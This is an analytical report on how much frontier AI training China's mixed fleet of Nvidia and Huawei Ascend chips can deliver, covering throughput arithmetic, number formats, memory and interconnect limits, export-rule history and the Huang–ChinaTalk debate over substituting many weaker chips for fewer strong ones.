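# How much frontier AI training China's mixed fleet of chips can deliver

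## From a count of chips to training throughput

China's AI developers train their models on an unusually mixed fleet of chips. Much of it comes from the US company Nvidia, whose chips dominate AI training worldwide. Since October 2022, US export rules have barred the sale of Nvidia's best chips in China, so Chinese firms bought the A800, H800 and H20, which Nvidia had cut down to fit the rules. Smugglers have brought in some of the banned chips. Huawei supplies its own Ascend line, and smaller Chinese makers such as Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin add to the total. Analysts disagree about how large a model this fleet can train, partly because nobody knows exactly how many chips it contains, but also because the answer depends on more than the chips' advertised speed.

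The H20 illustrates the difficulty. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates Chinese purchases of the H20 at 1,495,352. That figure comes from a statistical model and is less precise than its digits suggest. Those chips equal only 223,658 "H100-equivalents", the usual common unit. Yet the article judges the H20 arguably better than the H100 at running finished models for users.

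*AI Chip Sales*, an Epoch AI dataset that many such estimates draw on, measures chips against Nvidia's H100, a very widely used AI chip released in 2022. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the H100's figure. An H20 can do 296 trillion and an H100 can do 1,979 trillion, so an H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100. This conversion does not account for memory, networking or software.

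### The throughput formula

What a cluster of chips delivers in training is the product of four numbers:

*Delivered training throughput = number of chips × rated speed × model FLOPs utilization × productive time*

The number of chips here means the chips used in one training run, which may be a small share of those a company or country owns.

A chip's rated speed is the most arithmetic it can do per second according to its specification. It is measured in FLOP/s, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A rating means little unless the number format is given. BF16 stores each number in 16 bits and FP8 in 8, and a chip that supports FP8 usually runs about twice as fast in it as in BF16, with some loss of accuracy.

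Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of rated speed that goes into the arithmetic the model itself requires while the run is going. Much of the rest is lost while chips wait for memory, for data from other chips, or for the slowest chip in a group. Some goes to extra work that MFU doesn't count. For example, engineers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later. MFU also depends on which rating it is measured against. A run with an MFU of 40% against a chip's BF16 rating has an MFU of 20% against an FP8 rating twice as high, so anyone multiplying rated speed by MFU has to use the same number format for both.

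Productive time is the share of elapsed time in which the run makes lasting progress. Suppose a fault stops a cluster every ten hours, and the operators save the state of the model once an hour. On average, each fault destroys half an hour of work. If restarting takes another half hour, the cluster loses about one hour in ten, so productive time is about 90%.

A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips, each rated at 400 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, has a rated peak of 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. With an MFU of 35% and productive time of 90%, it delivers 4 × 10¹⁸ × 0.35 × 0.90 = 1.26 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a little under a third of that peak.

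A good rule of thumb is that training a model takes six FLOPs per active parameter per token. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and a token is a word or a piece of one. When a token passes forward through the model, each active parameter requires one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOPs. Training then works backward through the model to find out how each parameter should change. This takes two more calculations of about the same size, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to compute the correction to the parameters, which adds four FLOPs. The rule counts only active parameters because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and the rest take up memory but require no arithmetic. It leaves out most of the arithmetic for attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another, so it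 somewhat underestimates the total for very long texts.

A model with 40 billion active parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. The hypothetical cluster would finish in 33 days, compared with 10.5 days at its rated speed.

Because the factors multiply, the same percentage loss in any of them lowers throughput by the same amount. If poor networking reduces the MFU from 35% to 28%, the run lengthens to 41 days, just as it would if 2,000 of the 10,000 chips were removed, but the networking loss would not show up in a chip count.

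### Memory and arithmetic

An AI chip does its arithmetic on a piece of silicon called the logic die and keeps most of its data in separate memory nearby. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which data can move between the two. Whether it limits a task depends on the task's arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOPs it performs for each byte it moves. An H100 can do 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and move 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so a task must perform about 295 FLOPs per byte to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. Below that, memory bandwidth limits the task's speed and the units sit idle part of the time.

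Text generation falls far short of 295 FLOPs per byte when a chip serves one user at a time. The model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chip must read all the active parameters again for each token. *Memory-Bound Inference*, a set of technical notes, works through the example of LLaMA-2-7B, whose 7 billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes in BF16. Each new token takes about 14 billion FLOPs and requires the chip to read 14 billion bytes, which is an intensity of 1 FLOP per byte. Reading the parameters takes an H100 about 4.2 milliseconds, which limits it to roughly 238 tokens a second however fast its arithmetic is.

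An H20 would do better. Its memory moves 4.0 trillion bytes per second, so it could read the same 14 gigabytes in 3.5 milliseconds. That makes it about a fifth faster than the H100 at this task, even though it has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic throughput. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), published by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis before the H20 went on sale, gave a similar figure of over 20% for running language models. The 1.5 million H20s are therefore equivalent to nearly 1.8 million H100s for work limited by memory bandwidth, but only 224,000 for work limited by arithmetic.

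The effect is more extreme in large models. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* considers a model of 1.6 trillion parameters spread over 20 H100s. The arithmetic for one pass through the model takes about 0.05 milliseconds and reading the parameters takes 27, so the chips use about 0.2% of their rated speed. (The essay's rating for the H100 is too generous, but the proper one would only raise the share to 0.3%.)

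Operators avoid this problem by serving many users together. The chip then uses each parameter it fetches for every user in the batch, so arithmetic intensity rises with batch size. The gain is limited because the chip must also store and read a separate record of each user's conversation, and users do not share these records as they share parameters. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that for AI agents, which accumulate long histories, memory capacity also becomes a limit, and that a chip can then underuse both its arithmetic units and its memory bandwidth.

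In pre-training, the long first training on a large body of text, the text already exists, so the model does not, by contrast, have to generate it one token at a time. A single training step can process millions of tokens, and each parameter that a chip fetches serves thousands of them. This raises arithmetic intensity well above what the chip needs, and the arithmetic units become the bottleneck. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says that processing capability usually limits training, while memory bandwidth usually limits inference, the running of finished models. There are exceptions for both. Reading a user's prompt is part of inference, but the chip can process all the prompt's tokens together, and for a prompt of 2,048 tokens the intensity passes 1,000 FLOPs per byte. The reinforcement learning that developers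 now apply after pre-training is part of training, but it requires the model to generate large numbers of answers for scoring, which takes a lot of memory bandwidth.

H100-equivalents measure raw computing speed, which is the right thing to measure for pre-training, though they do so only on paper. They can be badly wrong for inference, so Epoch AI has since built a separate index for it. The index, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while its computing capacity as usually measured grew 2.6-fold.

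### Links between chips

No single chip can train a large model in a reasonable time, so developers divide the work among many chips, which have to exchange results constantly. Some exchanges happen inside every layer of the model. Others happen at the end of each step, when chips that have worked on different batches of text combine their corrections to the model. Good software runs part of this communication while the chips are computing, but the chips have to wait for the rest, which lowers MFU.

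Clusters have two kinds of network. The fastest links join a limited group of chips, called the scale-up domain, and a slower scale-out network joins these groups into a cluster. The usual scale-up domain has 8 chips in Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20, and 72 in the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch AI puts the speed at 900 gigabytes per second inside a 72-chip Blackwell rack and 100 outside it. *Token economics* (2026) explains why this gap matters so much for mixture-of-experts models. The developer places different experts on different chips, and any chip may need to send a token to any expert, so a layer of the model runs well only if it fits inside one scale-up domain.

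Unlike Nvidia, Huawei joins many weaker chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of them into one domain, with 400 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per chip.

### How export rules shaped the chips

The US Commerce Department's October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached two thresholds. The first was a processing power score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's rated speed (in trillions of operations per second) by the number of bits in the format. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for the chip's links to other chips, counting both directions. Nvidia's A100, its leading chip in wide use at the time, scored 4,992 and 600.

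Nvidia only had to reduce one of the two numbers, and it chose link speed. The A800 is an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 is an H100 with its links slowed from 900 to 400. Both chips kept their full arithmetic speed, which is why ChinaTalk counts each H800 as one full H100-equivalent and calls both chips "barely downgraded".

In October 2023 the department closed this route by dropping the test on links, so that processing power alone could bring a chip under the controls. It also added a limit on processing power per unit of chip area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second and so scores 2,368, just below one of the new thresholds, 2,400. Patel and colleagues described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures. The revised rule did not restrict memory bandwidth or links, so the H20 kept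 the H100's full link speed and received faster memory.

The two rules therefore affected different factors in the throughput formula. An H800 has the same rated speed as an H100, so any weakness in practice must appear as a lower MFU. An H20 lacks most of that rated speed, but its large memory and high link bandwidth should make a high MFU easy to reach.

H20 sales stopped in April 2025, when the US government began requiring a license for them. That December the Trump administration announced it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has the same logic die as the H100 but larger, faster memory.

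Huawei faces a different constraint, since it can design what it likes but has trouble getting its chips made. The Ascend 910B reached Chinese cloud companies in 2023, and Patel and colleagues placed it between the A100 and the H100. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) lists 16-bit ratings from 280 to 400 trillion FLOP/s for different variants. The most common is 320, much closer to the A100's 312 than to the H100's 989. The 910C, which followed in 2024, puts two logic dies in one package and reaches 780 to 800 trillion FLOP/s.

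The 2026 Ascend 950 looks like a step back. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that it scores lower than the 910C on the export rules' measure of processing power. By calculation, the 950 scores about 8,000 and the 910C 12,800. Epoch AI notes that Huawei shrank the two logic dies from about 665 square millimeters each to about 400, and thinks manufacturing is the likely reason. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, while the 950 depends much more on China's SMIC. SMIC's production line is less mature, and a smaller die is more likely to come out without a defect.

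However, the 950 supports FP8 and the 910C does not, which gives the 950 one advantage for training that the total doesn't reflect. A developer who can train in FP8 gets up to 1,000 trillion FLOP/s from a 950, compared with 800 trillion in BF16 from a 910C.

Huawei sells the 950 in two versions with the same logic but different memory, to suit tasks with different arithmetic intensity. The 950PR is meant for reading prompts and has slower, more plentiful memory. The 950DT is meant for generating text and has scarce high-bandwidth memory.

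| Chip | BF16 speed, trillion FLOP/s | 8-bit speed, trillion per second | H100-equivalents | Memory, GB | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Link speed, GB/s each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 (FP8) | 1.00 | 80 | 3.35 | 450 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 (FP8) | 1.00 | 141 | 4.8 | 450 |
| Nvidia A800 | 312 | 624 (INT8) | 0.32 | 80 | 2.0 | 200 |
| Nvidia H800 | 989 | 1,979 (FP8) | 1.00 | 80 | 3.35 | 200 |
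| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 (FP8) | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 | 450 |
| Ascend 910B | 280–400 | 560–800 (INT8) | about 0.34 | 64 | 1.6 | about 200 |
| Ascend 910C | 780–800 | about 1,500–1,600 (INT8) | about 0.77 | 128 | 3.2 | 400 |
| Ascend 950PR | about 500 | 1,000 (FP8) | 0.51 | 128 | 1.6 | 1,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | about 500 | 1,000 (FP8) | 0.51 | 144 | 4.0 | 1,000 |

The 950's BF16 speed is half its FP8 rating. Its link speed is the rate at which a chip can send data into Huawei's 8,192-chip system, but the chip may not be able to send data at that rate to every other chip in the system.

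### Ratings that do not match

Every speed in the table is a dense rating, which includes only operations the chip actually performs. Nvidia also advertises a "sparse" rating, twice as high, which includes operations the chip skips. Its recent chips can skip half the work when two of the four parameters in each block are zero. Ordinary training does not produce zeros in this pattern, so the sparse rating does not apply to it.

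Comparing one chip's sparse rating with another's dense rating gives a misleading ratio. When the H200 decision came out, the semiconductor research firm TechInsights reported that the H200 has 13 times the compute performance of the H20. Its *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) gives the underlying figures as 3,958 and 296, but the first is the H200's sparse rating and the second is the H20's dense one. With dense ratings for both, 1,979 and 296, the ratio is 6.7. McGuire puts it at "over six times". IFP's "almost 6x" is probably the same ratio expressed as an increase, since 6.7 times as fast is 5.7 times faster. Someone who used the larger figure would count China's 1.5 million H20s as equivalent to about 112,000 H200s, half as many as the dense ratings imply.

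The error is common enough to be worth checking for. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* credits Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, with about 10,000 trillion FLOP/s of "dense FP8 performance". In its own count of Chinese compute, ChinaTalk treats a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, which would be roughly 5,000 trillion FLOP/s.

Number formats also skew comparisons, even when everyone uses dense ratings. Epoch AI rates Nvidia's B300 as 6.75 times as fast as an Ascend 950 in the 4-bit format FP4. But IFP, writing in late 2025, thought that most training did not yet use FP4, and estimated that a B300 was three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8. In FP8, the B300 would be about 4.5 times as fast as the Ascend 950.

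H100-equivalents have a version of this problem. The unit accepts either FP8 or INT8 as the 8-bit format, and INT8 handles whole numbers, which suit inference much better than training. The 910C's INT8 rating is also unpublished, and You et al. assumed it to be about double the 16-bit figure. This does no harm if everyone trains in BF16, where a 910C has about 0.8 of an H100's rated speed, close to its H100-equivalent score. But if a developer trains in FP8 on H800s, each H800 is rated at 1,979 TFLOP/s, compared with 800 for the 910C in BF16. The 910C then has about 0.4 of an H800's rated speed, before accounting for utilization or failures.

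## The case that more chips can make up for weaker ones

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of the view that China can train large models on the chips it has. In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told him that China's chipmakers were stuck at 7nm, an older manufacturing process, and by some estimates could produce only a tenth as much computing power as the US had. Huang answered that AI is "a parallel computing problem" and that the Chinese could "just gang up more chips, even if they're 7nm". He added, "When you have an abundance of energy, it makes up for chips."

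Huang also thought China had already passed the amount of computing power that worried Patel. Anthropic had just announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company withheld it from the public. According to Huang, Anthropic had trained it on a "fairly mundane" amount of ordinary hardware, which China has in abundance. He gave no figure for either amount.

Huawei's leaders had been making the same argument for some time. In June 2025 its founder, Ren Zhengfei, conceded that the company's chips were a generation behind but said that "group computing" could make up for this, Asia Times reported. Eric Xu, then the company's rotating chairman, said in an interview quoted by Sun (2025) in *Huawei's Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei's Rotating Chair*: "You use five chips? I can use ten." In his keynote speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) said that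 Huawei concentrates on combining chips because it has no access to advanced manufacturing.

The argument rests on four premises:

1. Training divides into pieces that many chips can work on at once.
2. Chips can exchange results while they compute, so the exchange costs little time.
3. China has plenty of electricity, so it can afford inefficient chips.
4. Huawei has spent decades building telecom networks and knows how to connect chips in large numbers.

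If all four premises hold, it makes more sense to compare whole systems than single chips. The first two concern physics and mathematics, so whether they are true doesn't depend on the country. The third concerns what China can supply, and the fourth is partly technical and partly about supply. The argument also requires China to have the extra chips.

### 384 chips against 72

Supporters usually point to the CloudMatrix 384, a cloud service that runs on a Huawei machine launched in March 2025. The machine joins 384 Ascend 910C chips into one scale-up domain. Its closest Nvidia counterpart is the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Dylan Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) judged that Huawei's chips were a generation behind but that its way of joining them was arguably a generation ahead. The essayist Leon Liao gives totals for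 both systems in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*, and the other figures below follow from those totals.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| BF16 speed per chip, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 0.78 | 2.5 | 0.31 |
| Total BF16 speed, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Total memory, TB | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.6 |
| Total memory bandwidth, TB/s | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
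| Total scale-up link bandwidth, TB/s | 134 | 65 | 2.1 |
| Power, kW | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |
| Energy per FLOP at rated speed, trillionths of a joule | 1.86 | 0.81 | 2.3 |

Each 910C is a little under a third as fast as a Blackwell chip, but Huawei's system has more than five times as many chips, so it is 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's. Its lead in memory is larger. In the podcast, Dwarkesh Patel objected that China's older memory was too slow, and Huang replied, "Huawei is a networking company." When a model is spread over many chips, each chip reads only its own share of the parameters, so their memory bandwidths add up. If the network is good enough, a large group of chips with slow memory can read a model faster than a small group with fast memory.

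The drawback of Huawei's system is its power use. At its rated speed, the CloudMatrix draws 559 kilowatts to do 300 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second, or 1.86 trillionths of a joule per FLOP, which is 2.3 times Nvidia's figure. Patel and colleagues put the penalty slightly higher, at 2.5 times the power per FLOP and 4.1 times the total power, which would fit a lower estimate of the Nvidia rack's consumption (about 136 kilowatts).

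A developer using the CloudMatrix needs 3.2 times as many chips and 2.3 times as much electricity to match Nvidia's BF16 speed. It also needs about ten times as many racks, because each CloudMatrix fills 16.

The system totals make Huawei look stronger than it is in two ways. First, they depend on what counts as a system. Two NVL72s have a combined BF16 speed of 360 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, more than the CloudMatrix, and draw about half as much power. They would be two scale-up domains with a slower network between them, so Huawei keeps a networking advantage in how many chips it can join with fast links. But the CloudMatrix's higher total speed than a single NVL72 is weak evidence of which country can train the larger model.

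The comparison also depends on the number format. A developer able to train in FP8, which the 910C lacks, would get 360 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s from one NVL72, compared with 300 × 10¹⁵ from the CloudMatrix in BF16. Huawei's system would then be slower in total and use 4.6 times as much energy per operation, double the ratio when both systems use BF16.

### Dividing the work

Huang's first premise is the most secure, because every large model today is trained by dividing the work among many chips. Suppose a training step covers 16 million tokens. With 10,000 fast chips, each processes 1,600 tokens. With 32,000 chips that are 3.2 times slower, each processes 500 tokens and finishes in the same time. Real clusters also divide up the model itself, but the principle is similar.

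Training work cannot be divided among ever more chips, because each step starts from the parameters that the previous one produced. Developers who add chips must either cut each step into smaller pieces or put more tokens into it, and once a step is large enough, extra tokens improve the model less and less. If developers tripled the number of chips to make up for slow ones and then needed many more tokens to reach the same quality, that would be evidence that they had hit this limit.

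The second premise is less certain. If a chip needs 10 milliseconds for a piece of arithmetic and 6 to exchange the results of another piece, good software can do both at once, so the exchange adds no time. If the exchange takes 14 milliseconds, the chip sits idle for 4 of them. This helps weaker chips, because a chip that computes a third as fast needs links only a third as fast. By the totals above, the 910C computes 3.2 times slower than a Blackwell chip but its links are only 2.6 times slower, so it has about 24% more link bandwidth for each unit of arithmetic.

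Splitting a job into more pieces usually creates more traffic, which can reduce or erase the advantage of having more chips. How much is lost depends on how developers split the model and on the slower network outside each 384-chip CloudMatrix. The best test is the MFU that developers get. In BF16, the CloudMatrix matches an NVL72 as long as its MFU is at least 60% of Nvidia's, so if the NVL72 reaches 40%, the CloudMatrix needs only 24%. Below that, it would deliver less computing than the NVL72 despite having 384 chips instead of 72. The case for using more chips would also be weaker if MFU fell steadily as developers trained the same model on more Ascends.

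### Electricity

Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that China has data centers "sitting completely empty, fully powered". SemiAnalysis is nearly as confident about China's power supply, and wrote in its analysis of the CloudMatrix that China had added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has.

The extra electricity is a modest expense. Ten CloudMatrix systems would finish the earlier example, a training run of 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, in 44 days, with the same MFU of 35% and productive time of 90%. They would use 5.9 gigawatt-hours, excluding building cooling, while Nvidia's racks would use 2.6 gigawatt-hours for the same run. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference is about $340,000, which is small compared with the cost of the 3,840 AI chips in the ten systems.

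The whole fleet would need more power, but still an amount a country could manage. A thousand CloudMatrix systems would draw 559 megawatts, compared with about 242 for Nvidia racks with the same total BF16 speed. The premise that the power demand is manageable would fail if Chinese developers had working chips they could not run for lack of power.

But Huang's claim that energy "makes up for chips" is only partly true. Cheap electricity lets a developer use chips that would otherwise be too inefficient to be worth running, but once every chip is running, more electricity does not speed up training.

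### The supply of chips

SemiAnalysis headed its discussion of the subject "China has No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints". The hardest premise for Huang to defend is that China has enough chips. When Patel asked him how many chips Huawei had shipped, Huang answered, "A ton. Millions."

China may be able to get enough chips to make up for their weaker performance. In April 2025 Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had obtained 2.9 million TSMC logic dies through another company, despite US sanctions. That was enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs across 2024 and 2025. Huawei had also stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, mainly from Samsung, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. The Chinese foundry SMIC was expanding, and SemiAnalysis thought it could greatly increase production if the US did not tighten its controls on tools and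 materials.

Yet matching the BF16 speed of one million Blackwell chips would take 3.2 million 910Cs, twice as many as that memory stockpile would cover. Huawei has since announced its own high-bandwidth memory for the Ascend 950, so the stockpile is no longer a fixed limit on how many chips the company can make. But Huawei still has to manufacture the new memory in volume.

Some evidence already counts against this premise. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that leaders at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen have said a lack of computing power holds them back. Huang replied that Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips because they are better and easier to program. That explains why the companies prefer Nvidia, but not why they would be short of computing power if Huawei could sell them more chips.

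### Huawei's network

Huawei's skill in networking is easier to document. Copper cables carry data quickly only over short distances, so a machine spread over many cabinets needs optical links, and optical parts are expensive, power-hungry and prone to failure. Nvidia announced a 256-chip system of this kind in 2022 but never put it into production, which SemiAnalysis attributes to these problems. The CloudMatrix uses 6,912 optical modules, or 18 per chip, and Huawei has managed to sell it. Xu counted more than 300 of the underlying machines in September 2025. A year later, Huawei said the count had passed 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

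In a second essay, *Huawei's Interconnect Bet*, Liao explains that Huawei's UnifiedBus protocol aims to narrow the gap between fast and slow links so that thousands of chips can work as one machine. Liao acknowledges that the long-term stability and real utilization of Huawei's largest systems are unproven.

Huawei's own projections do not show whether utilization would fall in a larger system. Xu said that the Atlas 950, a planned system of 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips, would have 17 times the training performance of the 384-chip machine, with 21 times as many chips. Xu did not say whether the performance figure assumes FP8 or BF16. If it assumes FP8, the new system's rated speed is about 27 times as high, so utilization would have to fall by more than a third. If it assumes BF16, the rated speed is only about 14 times as high, so utilization would have to rise.

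The systems Huawei has shown since are also smaller than the ones it planned. TMTPost's *昇腾950超节点真机首展，专为万亿级大模型训练与高并发推理设计* (2026) reported that the Atlas 950 on display in July 2026 had 1,024 chips. Xu had promised up to 15,488 chips for the next generation, but the system Huawei presented in September 2026 has 4,096. One possible reason is that customers want smaller machines. It would be more worrying for Huawei if larger versions lost too much time to faults or waiting.

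The new system does address the power problem. TechNode reports that it replaces 40,000 optical modules with 5,500 new units and saves more than 550 kilowatts. That is about 134 watts per chip, which gives some idea of how much power optical links can use.

### Judging the system as a whole

Liao wrote the first essay in reply to ChinaTalk, which had argued that many weak chips cannot do the work of a modern cluster. Liao accepts most of ChinaTalk's technical points, but he thinks it is a mistake to picture weak chips on "traditional networks" in "fragmented clusters", when Huawei designs its chips, links, memory and software together. He adds that export controls often prevent Chinese buyers from choosing Nvidia's better systems, so even a domestic system half as efficient would find customers, whose engineers would then improve its software by using it.

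Liao is right that the comparison should include the network, but good links inside a machine do not combine machines that belong to different owners. Xu says the first 300 or so machines went to over 20 customers, so each customer had at most about 15 on average, or fewer than 6,000 chips. If software improves with use, as hoped, the fleet may deliver more later, but that does not change what it can deliver now.

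### Commercial interests

Huang and Huawei both gain if people believe the argument. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, and US export controls look pointless if China can train the same models without Nvidia's chips. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of spending years "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huawei's interest is more direct because it sells the systems Xu praised in his keynote, where he said the company intends to make its money in AI from hardware.

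Huang's case also has internal tensions. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who discloses that he owns Nvidia shares, lists several in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. For example, Huang says that Nvidia's chips are much better than China's, but also that selling them to China would make little difference to what China can do. He called China's computing power "enormous" and, later in the same conversation, said the US had 100 times more than anywhere else.

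None of this makes the engineering wrong. SemiAnalysis was very impressed by the CloudMatrix, but its policy conclusion was the opposite of Huang's. It urged the US government to tighten its controls on the memory, tools and materials that Huawei needs to build more of these systems.

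## The case that the fleet's paper total overstates what it can train

A week after Huang's podcast appeared, ChinaTalk responded with a story about two imaginary countries, Nvidiana and Huaweiopolis. Each has 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power. Nvidiana has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of Nvidia's newest and 600,000 H100s and H800s. It keeps the newest in a handful of data centers, where tens of thousands can work on one training run. Huaweiopolis has about 7 million chips. Only 50,000 are top models, and they are scattered across several clusters. Another 450,000 are older Nvidia chips and Ascend 910Bs. The remaining 6.5 million are H20s, other older chips and converted general-purpose hardware.

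According to ChinaTalk, Nvidiana can train the next generation of leading models but Huaweiopolis cannot, and "more chips will not close the gap", which directly contradicts Huang.

Other critics of the paper total make a milder claim. Blablová and Rahman (2025) wrote in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that defects and scattered ownership make large-scale training on Chinese chips much harder, though still possible at a higher cost. Epoch AI calls H100-equivalents an "on-paper comparison" and expects Huawei's chips to deliver less in use than their H100-equivalent ratings suggest, mainly because Huawei's CANN software is immature. McGuire compared Huawei with Nvidia using advertised speeds and thinks real tests would widen the gap.

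China's real fleet gets much less of its computing power from slow chips than Huaweiopolis's does. ChinaTalk itself counts about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. H800s, 910Cs and smuggled Nvidia chips supply nearly 1.1 million of these, or 59%, and a typical chip in any of those groups has at least three-quarters of an H100's rated 8-bit speed. In Huaweiopolis, chips that fast would supply less than 30% of the total, even if the whole middle tier consisted of H800s.

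### Number formats

ChinaTalk gives three technical reasons why many weak chips do worse than a few strong ones. The first is that Nvidia's Blackwell chips can calculate in FP4, a 4-bit number format, so a comparison based on 8-bit speed leaves out their fastest mode.

Hopper chips support FP8, including the H800 and H20 that China bought legally. ChinaTalk also says that Hopper chips can handle INT8 "at best", a mistake that matters for training. The important chips without FP8 are the Ascend 910B and 910C.

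A faster number format helps only developers who train in it. The table shows how many chips of each kind equal the rated speed of one B300, a recent Blackwell chip. A chip that lacks the B300's format has to use the fastest training format it supports.

| Format used on the B300 | H800s needed | Ascend 910Cs needed | Ascend 950s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| FP8 | 2.3 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
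| FP4 | 6.8 | 17 | 6.8 |

If everyone trains in BF16, the missing formats don't reduce China's training capacity. In FP8, the 910C loses almost half its value relative to Nvidia's chips, while the 950 roughly keeps its value. This affects at least one important developer. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that DeepSeek trains its models in FP8. DeepSeek has converted finished models to INT8 to run them on 910Cs, but that helps with inference rather than training.

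The effect on the whole fleet is moderate. ChinaTalk counts China's 910Bs and 910Cs as about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Measured against H100s training in FP8, they would be worth about 360,000, which would cut the total for chips inside China by roughly a fifth. That reduction is an upper limit, because developers who train in FP8 usually keep some sensitive steps in higher-precision formats.

A shift to FP4 would make the paper total overstate the fleet's training capacity even more. ChinaTalk says that newer models are trained in FP4, whereas IFP thought in late 2025 that most training was not. If FP4 becomes standard for pre-training, the H800's throughput will drop from less than half of a B300's to about a seventh, but its score in H100-equivalents won't change.

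### Memory bandwidth

ChinaTalk's second reason is that weak chips have slow memory, so their arithmetic units sit idle waiting for data. This argument is explicitly about inference, and even for inference Huaweiopolis is a poor example. The H20 has faster memory than the H100. If all 6.5 million of Huaweiopolis's weakest chips were H20s, together they could move 26 million terabytes per second. Nvidiana's entire fleet could move about 5.7 million, assuming its newest chips are Blackwells and its older ones are similar to A100s.

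For pre-training, a chip's memory bandwidth matters relative to how much arithmetic the chip can do. ChinaTalk contrasts the 910C's 3.2 terabytes per second with Blackwell's 8, but the 910C also does much less arithmetic. In BF16, a task must perform about 250 FLOPs per byte to keep a 910C busy, compared with 295 for an H100 and about 310 for a Blackwell chip. Memory bandwidth should therefore limit the 910C slightly less than its Nvidia rivals.

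Epoch AI's production estimates also put Huawei further behind Nvidia in computing power than in memory bandwidth. If Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its 2026 output would have about 1.4% of the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's output and about 0.5% of the computing power.

McGuire says that training needs high memory bandwidth as well as fast arithmetic, which is true for some of the work. Blablová and Rahman list several operations that are limited by memory, such as updating the parameters at the end of each training step. Reinforcement learning adds more because the model has to generate text. But these operations also slow down Nvidia's chips, so they are a weak reason to lower the estimate for China's fleet in particular.

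Memory capacity may be a more serious problem than bandwidth. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, each with less memory than an H800. Cunningham reports that Meituan called memory its primary bottleneck. When each chip holds less of the model, the developer has to spread the model over more chips, which then have to exchange more data.

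### Network bandwidth

ChinaTalk's best technical argument is that training on many weak chips creates extra traffic between them. Strong chips with plenty of memory can do more work before exchanging data, so at some point adding weak ones stops helping.

Suppose a cluster takes 4 seconds to do the arithmetic for a training step and 3 seconds to combine the corrections from different chips. Good software overlaps the two, so the step takes 4 seconds. The developer then switches to chips that are a third as fast and uses three times as many. Each chip has a third as many tokens to process, so the arithmetic still takes 4 seconds. But if each chip holds as much of the model as before, it has as many corrections to send. With links half as fast, the exchange takes 6 seconds. The step therefore takes 6 seconds instead of 4, and MFU falls by a third.

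Doubling the number of chips again would cut the arithmetic to 2 seconds, but the step would still take about 6 seconds. Putting more tokens into each step would help only up to a point, though dividing the model differently might reduce the traffic.

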